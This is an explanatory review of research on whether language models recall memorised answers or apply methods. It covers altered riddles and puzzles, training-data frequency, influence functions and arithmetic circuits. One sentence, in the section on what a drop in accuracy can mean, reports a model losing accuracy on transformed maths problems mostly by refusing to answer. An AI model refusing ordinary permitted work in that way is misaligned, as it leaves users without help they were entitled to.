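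Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the notation, by asking which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, got these percentages right:

| Base | Next number | Sum, answered directly | Sum, with written steps | Sum, with steps and 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
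| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly interpreted base 9 correctly, but it got fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums right when it answered directly. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. Its accuracy at addition therefore depended partly on how common each base probably was in its training data.

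GPT-4 could still have had a method. System C, which adds column by column, would also fail in base 9 if it kept using its ordinary table of one-digit sums. It would carry correctly but get wrong answers, because its entry for 7 + 8, for example, would still be 15 instead of 16. The results in the last column of the table also suggest that GPT-4 had much of what it needed to add in base 9. Sixteen worked examples raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, though they cover only a tiny share of the possible sums.

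Wu and colleagues see a further sign of memorisation in GPT-4's results on longer numbers. When the model wrote out its steps, its accuracy fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They argue that extra digits should matter less if the model has memorised the answers. But accuracy also falls slowly when a method makes few mistakes. A system that gets each column right 62% of the time will get about 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, close to GPT-4's results in base 9. At 99% per column, the figures are 98% and 96%. GPT-4 may simply have learned to carry more reliably in base 10. Wu and colleagues also say that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that models good at the usual version of a task were generally better at the altered one too.

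Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, ran a similar test on models trained by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding correct final answers. They found that ordinary held-out questions were no longer very informative. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.0% on a test of competition mathematics whether they had trained it on separate questions or on the test questions themselves. They therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite such problems so that each stated a new rule that contradicted a standard one. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.80% on ordinary problems to 41.20% on the rewritten ones, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.20% to 36.00%.

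One of the new rules put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The model had to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) for x = 0. Under the new rule, the top is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the bottom is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, got −2 on both top and bottom, and answered 1. The rewritten problems changed many other rules too. To count the divisors of 12, one normally writes it as 2² × 3¹, adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. Under a new rule that adds the results instead, the answer is 5, but the model still answered 6.

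In both examples, the model wrote out a calculation that was correct under the ordinary rule. It probably did not have the answer 1 stored for that fraction. It had learned a method and kept using it even though the problem ruled it out.

### Riddles without the trick

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. In one altered version, a man has to measure out exactly four litres to escape, but one of his jugs already holds four litres, so he can leave without pouring anything. The best models solved nearly all the original puzzles, but OpenAI's o3 solved 89 of the altered ones (60%), Gemini 2.5 Pro 87 and GPT-4o 44 (30%). The paper's title refers to a common error, in which a model confidently gives the original puzzle's solution even though it doesn't fit the altered version.

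In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick, then compared how models and people answered the real and altered riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 people each answered three real riddles and three altered ones. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

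People's scores show that the altered riddles were not especially hard or obscure. But Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, so the scores do not show how people behave when they have memorised it. Somebody who has told the cowboy joke for years might also say the horse is called Sunday before noticing the word "Monday".

Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised the wording. They gave the models the first 40% of the words of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot test, because 20% is often too little to identify a riddle, while after 60% much of what remains is a stock question such as "How is that possible?" All nine models could complete a riddle about an echo almost exactly, but there were others that none could complete. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro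 did best, with 13 of the 30 riddles each.

Memorising a riddle helped models answer the real version but hurt them on the altered one. When a model's completion was one standard deviation closer to the original, the odds of a right answer were 1.43 times as high for the real riddle and 0.76 times as high for the altered one. For a model that would otherwise be right half the time, this would raise accuracy to about 59% on the real riddle and lower it to about 43% on the altered one. This is better evidence of recall than the overall drop, because it links the errors to particular riddles the models had memorised.

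A model that has memorised a riddle can still correctly answer an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0% on the real riddles and 86.0% on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which had memorised as many, fell from 97.7% to 34.6%.

### What a drop can mean

If a model gives the original answer to an altered problem, recall is an obvious explanation. Researchers can test this explanation by keeping the altered problem's logic but removing its resemblance to the original. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using well-known puzzles that they had made trivial. One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the task is to determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, because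 each meeting changes the difference between any two of the counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to end up maroon, for example, the purple and yellow counts must both reach 0, so their difference must be a multiple of 3 from the start. The starting differences between the three counts are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. The reworded trivial version is about football fans who switch teams when they meet, again with two groups of equal size. Malek and colleagues made all three versions for 64 puzzles, and these are some of the percentages that models got right:

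| Model | Original | Trivial | Trivial and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models tested did better on the reworded puzzles than on the trivial ones with the familiar wording. The logic is the same in both, so a lack of ability cannot explain the difference. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, so most of its drop came from the wording, but o1 regained only 9 of 27. Either the trivial puzzles were hard for o1 for some other reason, or the reworded ones still resembled the originals closely enough to mislead it.

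Malek and colleagues also read the models' solutions to a larger set of 97 trivial puzzles. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer and its solution almost exactly matched the one for the original puzzle, which is hard to explain without recall.

A model can also recall a method and use it where it does not fit. When o1 got the trivial chameleon puzzle, it again calculated remainders after division by 3. It found that the usual proof of impossibility no longer worked and correctly answered yes, but it missed that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes similar behaviour with a simple card-guessing problem, which models made harder by assuming that there were two cards. In both cases, the models carried out steps that work for many inputs, but they chose the wrong steps for the problem.

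The riddle results may be partly of this kind. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick, whether or not it was the one in the original. Nearly all riddles online have a trick, so looking for one in anything that sounds like a riddle is a useful heuristic. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could be a rational bet, but reply that the model would still be responding to how the question looks and not to what it means. That is a fair criticism, but the heuristic depends on a macrofeature, the style of a riddle, and would apply to riddles the model had never seen, so it differs from a stored answer to one riddle.

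Sometimes the altered problem is harder than the original. Wu and colleagues give the example of naming a note in a well-known tune after the tune has been moved to another key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. A lower score in the new key could come from the extra step.

Other altered problems have more than one reasonable answer. In one from *PHANTOM RECALL*, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say a frozen river is also plausible, but they accept only the expected answer. They rewrote 43 of the more open-ended alterations to limit the possible answers. When Fascendini and colleagues accepted valid answers other than the intended one, people's score on the real riddles rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. The drop in the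 models' scores remained under both sets of marking rules.

Chen and colleagues had three doctoral students check 50 of their rewritten problems. The students judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% to be solvable. Ambiguity in so few problems could not cause a drop of more than 30 points, but these checks did not cover whether the expected answers were right. One problem redefines speed as time divided by distance, and for a journey of 120 km in 2 hours its answer key gives 1/60 km/h, which has the right number but should be in h/km.

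A model may also treat the change as a mistake. In another altered puzzle from *PHANTOM RECALL*, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They can never collide, so the expected probability of a collision is 0. In the usual puzzle, each ant picks either direction at random, and the probability is 3/4. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. Many people would probably suspect an error too, because nobody can pick randomly from one option.

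In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with 158 pairs of simple text problems that they wrote in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars set off from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. More than 20 models scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Yan and colleagues then told the models that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording. Scores on the altered problems rose by only about 5 points and scores on the originals fell by about 3, leaving a gap of about 44 points.

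Charitable reading therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop. However, thirty-two of the altered problems had no solution, and telling a model that a problem is correct may lead it to look for a solution.

Some drops in accuracy have nothing to do with memory or reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, and Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52% on average, mostly because the model refused to answer.

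### Extended reasoning and newer models

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their nine models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of thought (intermediate text) before its final answer. They also asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Their results therefore apply to models that answer almost at once, and a model that could reread the question in a chain of thought might notice the Monday.

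The evidence that extended reasoning helps is mixed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that "thinking" models solved between 8 and 30 percentage points more of the altered puzzles than "non-thinking" ones. But they compared different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. Yan and colleagues tested the same models with and without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 73.7% to 81.9% on the original problems when it used extended reasoning, but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved slightly on the originals and got slightly worse on the altered problems.

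Those models date from early 2025. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) made the same comparison with newer models on 100 trick questions. One is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. Extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 74.0%. Both models did worse with it on some kinds of question, but there were only five questions of each kind, so those drops could easily be due to chance. The questions test whether a model avoids an obvious but wrong answer. They are not altered versions of famous questions, so that answer need not be one the model has memorised.

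Some models no longer lose much accuracy, or any, on altered problems. On Malek and colleagues' 64 puzzles, o3 scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the trivial versions, a difference of about one puzzle, but on the full set of 97 its score fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points on the altered riddles, reportedly without extended reasoning. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while some open models fell to zero on certain transformations. However, that benchmark changes how a problem is presented, so a stored answer is still right if the model recognises the problem.

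GPT-5.4 also got only 43.3% of the altered riddles right, so a model can do very well on one kind of altered problem and badly on another. A single study is therefore weak evidence that language models in general recite memorised answers, even if it finds a large drop in accuracy, or that a particular model has stopped reciting them, even if the drop is small.

### Heuristics that survive the change

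A model can pass these tests without using a method. Suppose the familiar problem is 47 + 38 and the altered one is 46 + 38. System B gets both right with its estimate and its table of last digits. It would pass any test that turns one two-digit sum into another, although it never carries. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models would also apply to many nearby numbers. A small change to a problem can reveal that a model stored the answer to the original, but the same heuristic often applies to both versions.

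Yan and colleagues took account of this by not letting their annotators change only the numbers, for example from 30 km/h to 60 km/h, because models cope well with different numbers. The problem about the two cars can be solved by dividing the distance by the sum of the speeds, whatever they are. A model can apply this short method without representing which way the cars are going. The version in which the cars drive apart is a better test because it needs a different approach.

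Altered problems can also become familiar. Wu and colleagues point out that we can't be sure how often a model has seen a supposedly unusual condition in training. Malek and colleagues have published their altered problems, as have Yan and colleagues, so later models may have trained on them. A model that has seen the problem about football fans could recall its answer as easily as the answer to the one about chameleons.

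A model could also learn a more general lesson from such examples. Fascendini and colleagues estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in 3.4% of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini may have worked out what each question required, or it may have learned another heuristic, that a riddle with no contradiction in it usually has a literal answer. That heuristic would be enough to answer the riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday.

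## Tracing answers back to training documents

Tests with altered problems usually assume that a model saw the original problem in training. For models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose training data is public, researchers can check whether it did. They can count how often the words of a question and its answer occur in the data. They can also estimate how much each document contributed to the answer, which is much harder but closer to what they want to know.

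### Common numbers and rare ones

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text, and compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on it. They gave the largest model, GPT-J, a few worked examples and then asked it to add or multiply two numbers, one below 100 and the other from 1 to 50. Its accuracy on multiplying 23 and on multiplying 24 differed by more than 20 percentage points, although the two are about equally hard for someone who can multiply.

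They summarised the effect as a performance gap:

gap = accuracy for the most common 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least common 10%

With two worked examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points, and 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gaps grew to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number occurred within five words of the correct answer. The gap vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end. With eight examples, it got 99.6% of these conversions right.

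Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to reason should do about as well with rare numbers as with common ones, but they do not claim that frequency caused the gap in accuracy. Common numbers may also be easier to multiply. Small numbers occur often in text, and multiplying by 3 takes fewer steps than multiplying by 83, so a model with an unreliable method would also do somewhat better with common numbers. Even if frequency were the cause, GPT-J need not have stored whole products, because it might have a method that works better with numbers that appeared more often in its training data.

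Testing whether frequency is a cause requires changing the training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Their data mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the more familiar name answers this question incorrectly. They trained small models on ordinary text with a small share of example comparisons added. At each stage of training, they checked whether the names' frequency, their order in the question or the countries' true areas best predicted a model's choices.

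When comparisons made up 0.1% of the data, the model's choices first followed frequency, then order, and finally the true areas. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the first stage became much weaker and correct comparisons began earlier. Frequency therefore helped cause the early heuristic, though selecting the text may also have changed its topics. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went through largely the same stages when trained on natural text alone. At its earliest available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its answers for 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine kinds in which the model must pick the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong.

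Even late in training, the small models did better when the right answer was the more common name. A gap like GPT-J's can therefore remain after a model has largely stopped relying on frequency. In the last stage, a model may still be recalling stored answers rather than using a method. The 215 countries and territories form only 23,005 pairs, and a small model trained on examples could store the result for each. Its choices would then follow the true areas as closely as if it had looked up and compared the two areas.

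### Distributional memorisation

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs in the training data also strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple linear formula captured a model's link between the two halves of a fact. This correlated more strongly with how often the halves occurred together (0.82) than with how often each occurred alone (0.66 and 0.59).

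Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended this kind of counting to whole tasks. They took short phrases from questions and from their correct answers, and paired those with similar meanings. In translation, for example, a pair might be a French phrase and its English equivalent. For a question phrase a and an answer phrase b, they then searched the Pile and calculated

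P(b | a) = (number of times a and b occur in the same document) / (number of times a occurs)

If a occurs 1,000 times and b is in the same document 200 times, this gives 0.2. Distributional memorisation is the rank correlation between these figures and the probabilities that a language model gives to the same answer phrases. It is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Wang and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and got these results, with three-word phrases for the first three rows:

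| Task | Distributional memorisation | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (MMLU) | Weaker | Falls |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | – |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Not significant | – |

Simple counts would have given a different impression, because in all four tests the larger models generally performed better where more matching phrase pairs occurred in the Pile. In translation, however, the probabilities they gave to particular phrases did not follow the counts, and larger models produced more phrase pairs that had never occurred together in a training document. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for translation and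 reasoning.

The high score for general knowledge is easier to interpret than the low scores. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, but a weak correlation can have causes other than generalisation. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems, so their probabilities give little evidence of how a model that can do mathematics does it. A lookup table that gave every stored answer a probability of 1 would also show no correlation, however much the counts varied. The results also depend on phrase length, since the two kinds of exam question had similar scores when the phrases were five words long. Another version of the measure, which *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also uses, predicts each token from the longest preceding passage that occurs in the training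 data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it never gave a higher correlation than phrase pairs did.

### Estimating a document's influence

Counting shows which documents contain certain words, but not whether they made a difference to the model. Counterfactual memorisation measures that difference by training models with and without a document. An influence function estimates it from a single trained model, by calculating what would happen if the document counted for slightly more in training:

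influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L(x, θ) is its loss on the document x. The gradient ∇L lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. The researcher wants to explain the quantity f, usually the logarithm of the probability of an answer, and ∇f is its gradient. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse favours weight changes that raise that loss only slightly. A document has a high score if the change in weights that would make it more probable would also make the answer more probable.

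For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². Training sets θ to the average, 5. The gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the influence of 9 on θ is 4. Each number counts for one third of the average, so the estimate is that removing 9 lowers θ by about 4/3, to 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. With a thousand numbers instead of three, the estimated change would be within about 0.1% of the true one.

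For a language model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to calculate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation that made the method practical for models with up to 52 billion weights. The approximation treats the layers as independent and includes only their feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. It leaves out attention, which moves information between tokens.

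### Facts and slopes

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this approximation to compare recall with reasoning. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. One factual question was about the name and height of the tallest mountain. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both found the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers chose only kinds of problem that a model got right at least 80% of the time.

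They then scored how much each of 5 million training documents influenced each answer. Each document was 512 tokens long, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens. Scoring all the training data for even one question would have taken about as much computation as training the model. They divided each score by the information in the answer (minus the logarithm of its probability) so that they could compare scores for long and short answers.

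To see whether the models might be retrieving answers, the researchers looked for each question's answer in the 500 most influential documents for that question, the top 0.01%. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
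| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a procedure in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The last row gives the number of documents that show how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 8), the formula gives (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3. One influential document was a short JavaScript program that calculates the equation of a line from any two points.

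Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. Across all 5 million documents, Ruis and colleagues found that the documents' influence scores were positively correlated between many questions of the same reasoning type, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, and neither did most control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning steps. Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

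This is what we would expect if the model had learned a method. If it had stored an answer for every pair of points, the most influential documents for a question should contain its answer and be of little use for other pairs. System A, the list of sums, works this way, since each training pair affects only its own answer. A document that teaches the formula helps with every pair of points.

However, the pattern also fits System B and its table of last digits, because each training example that adds numbers ending in 7 and 8 helps with every other such sum. Shared influence is therefore good evidence against a separate stored answer for each question, but it doesn't distinguish a method from a set of heuristics. The documents with formulas and code are better evidence of a method, if their influence comes from the procedure they describe.

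### Where the missing answers might be

The 5 million documents are only a sample, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents outside it that contain the answers. If the sample were 1% of the training data, for example, a document with ten copies would have only about a 10% chance of being in it. Ruis and colleagues think the models are unlikely to depend on such documents, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant and arithmetic this simple should hardly depend on rare texts.

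They also searched part of the sample for answers that had not ranked highly. They found at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but only three steps in total for the slope and equation questions. The 35B model answered only slope and equation questions, so its result of 0% may partly reflect a lack of answers to find.

For arithmetic, the training documents contained the answers, but those documents had little influence. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, suggest that this can happen even when a model has stored a fact, because it learns very common facts early, and by the end of training the documents that state them hardly change its weights. A sum like 7 − 4 = 3 must be among the most common facts in any large collection of text, so the model could have memorised it and the documents that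 contain it would still get low influence scores.

Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by searching all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data for the sources of 5,415 facts, using a different influence method called TrackStar. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's ten highest-scoring passages stated the fact. The figure for an ordinary search for matching words was 84.5%, but the passages it found had less effect on the model. One more training step on a passage from the word search raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.83 percentage points, compared with 2.11 points for a passage from TrackStar.

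Many influential passages supported an answer without stating it. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name. So even for factual questions, a document that states the answer need not be the most influential one. The correlations between questions in Ruis and colleagues' study are therefore stronger evidence than the absence of answers from the influential passages.

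*DATE-LM* (2025) found that word search loses its advantage when the facts are altered so that a source no longer shares the answer's wording. Influence methods then did better at finding the sources, and removing the documents these methods found changed the model's answers the most.

### What the scores measure

Influence scores can be wrong. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports consistently poor results on three tasks and gives approximation errors as one reason. Ruis and colleagues' scores also omit any effect documents have through attention, which other research has linked to some forms of reasoning. They don't account for fine-tuning either, although the answers came from fine-tuned models.

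The scores are also limited because they measure a document's influence on the probability of a text, here including the written steps, rather than on whether the answer is right. A document that contains the slope formula makes the model more likely to write the formula, and this alone could give the document a high score for every slope question. The model would then have memorised the formula but would still have to put the right numbers into it and calculate. That would be a method with a memorised starting point, like System C's, but the scores would mostly reflect the memorised part. Ruis and colleagues found that the layout of the steps explained some of the correlation, though they attribute most of it to the procedure. In a separate check with fine-tuning data, they removed the most influential documents and retrained a 7B model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the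 same number at random, so the scores are at least partly related to whether answers are right.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a plausible description of influential documents is only a hypothesis about why those documents matter. They describe an experiment on toxic language in which removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxic output by at most 10%. Some of those documents scored highly only because they shared common words with the test material.

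### Training on procedures

Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on instructions, such as the source code of a program, without showing them how to carry the instructions out. The models learned to run some of these procedures, though less reliably than when the instructions were in the prompt. A document that describes a procedure can therefore teach a model to carry it out, as Ruis and colleagues' explanation requires. This doesn't show that Command R learned to calculate slopes this way.

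Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning, again using only the feed-forward layers. Mathematics and programming examples each helped with the other subject, and difficult mathematics problems helped with both. They then replaced easy mathematics problems in the training data with hard ones, and hard programming tasks with easy ones. The model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on a programming test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about three more right answers. Higher scores also don't show whether the model learned methods or more useful heuristics.

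Two other studies use the word "procedural" more loosely. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models did better on two tests of common sense if they first trained on abstract data generated by simple procedures. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, gave models short descriptions of how to solve related problems while they worked on a question. This improved accuracy by 8.9% over a baseline that used the same amount of computation, and helped more than ordinary documents did. Because the models were given the procedures, the result shows that they can use them but doesn't show that they learned them in training.

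### Code models with undisclosed training data

This tracing is impossible when a developer keeps the training data secret, as is common for models that write code. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, instead tested eight code models on altered versions of 19 sets of problems, rewording the instructions or renaming the variables in five steps of increasing severity. Their sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. If a model scores 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.25 on successive versions, its sensitivity is 0.55. They expect a sudden drop if the model has memorised the original problem and a gradual decline if it has not.

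Scores were below 0.3 for summarising code and mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. They were unexpectedly low for two sets of problems that researchers had often suspected of being in the training data, at 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J and below 0.1 for CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to generalise from these problems. But they also point out that a model that has seen many copies of a problem may tolerate small changes to it without having learned anything more general. And a model that called every program vulnerable would have a sensitivity of zero. A high score is ambiguous too, because the model may lack the knowledge to deal with the altered version.

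The training data of one model, StarCoder, is known to include two of the problem sets, APPS and CodeContest, which allows a partial check of the test. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS but far lower on the other sets of programming problems, including CodeContest. The test therefore detected only one of the two known sets.

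## How language models add numbers internally

Influence scores connect an answer to training documents but do not show how the model gets from the question to the answer, so researchers have to look inside the network. Arithmetic suits this work because a table of sums and the method taught in school are both fully specified, and researchers can say in advance what each would look like. They have traced simple sums through several language models and found processes that do not neatly match either one.

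### Locating the parts that matter

As a network processes a text, each of its components produces numbers called activations. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activations with those it produced for a different prompt, then see how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues did this with Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For example, they could record a model's activations on "21 + 17 =", then run it on "226 − 68 =" with one component's activations swapped for the recorded ones. If 158 becomes less probable, or 38 more probable, that component contributes to the answer. They measured the effect as

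effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the probability after it. If the swap raises 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers 158 from 90% to 60%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

The components with the largest effects form a candidate circuit. To test it, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages over many arithmetic prompts, which removes whatever is specific to one problem. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

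faithfulness = (s(circuit) − s(nothing)) / (s(model) − s(nothing))

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Let s be the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. Faithfulness compares how much s rises above its value in a network with all its activations averaged, dividing the rise for the circuit alone by the rise for the whole model. If s is 0.5 for the averaged network, 0.98 for the circuit and 1 for the whole model, the faithfulness is 0.48/0.5, or 96%, which is also the average for the Llama3-8B circuit. This does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of problems right. Whenever s is below 1, another token has scored higher than the right answer, so a high average could hide many near misses. The test also used only problems that the model had solved, so the circuit explains the model's successes better than its mistakes.

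In Llama3-8B, a few attention components copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A simple classifier could reliably read the answer from the activations at that position only at layer 16 and later.

### How small contributions add up to 158

About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and found that many followed simple patterns. Some were active when the result, or one of the two numbers, was in a certain range. Others depended on a remainder, on particular digits or on whether the two numbers were equal. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. A neuron matched if the pattern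 fitted at least 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly.

An active neuron raises the scores of certain answers. The neuron for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, for example, helps 158 but also helps 157. A simplified case shows how such weak preferences can single out one number. Suppose that a model has only four rules, which favour

- numbers from 150 to 180
- numbers from 130 to 160
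- even numbers
- numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

Only 158 fits all four rules. If each rule multiplies the probability of the numbers that fit it by ten, relative to the rest, then 158 is the most probable answer from 0 to 999. But its probability is only 27%, because ten other numbers fit three of the rules and 119 fit two. If two neurons apply each rule instead of one, its probability rises to 90%, without any neuron having to identify 158 by itself.

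This also explains the results when Nikankin and colleagues switched neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The drop was only partial because the remaining patterns still favoured the right answer. Switching off neurons for several of the patterns that a problem fitted lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

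The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. The researchers had expected that the model might fail on problems with too few relevant neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. They don't count it as memorisation, because no neuron stores a particular problem with its answer. They don't count it as an algorithm either, because the heuristics work independently, in no particular order, and do not always give the right result. The errors are a weaker reason than the others, because Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, and a network that carried out a real algorithm with slightly noisy activations might do no better.

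Pythia-6.9B showed no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced, unlike the small networks that learned addition with remainders, which first stored answers and later switched to a method. The earliest version of Pythia-6.9B that was good at arithmetic, from training step 23,000 of 143,000, already depended on heuristic neurons, and the final set developed gradually from there.

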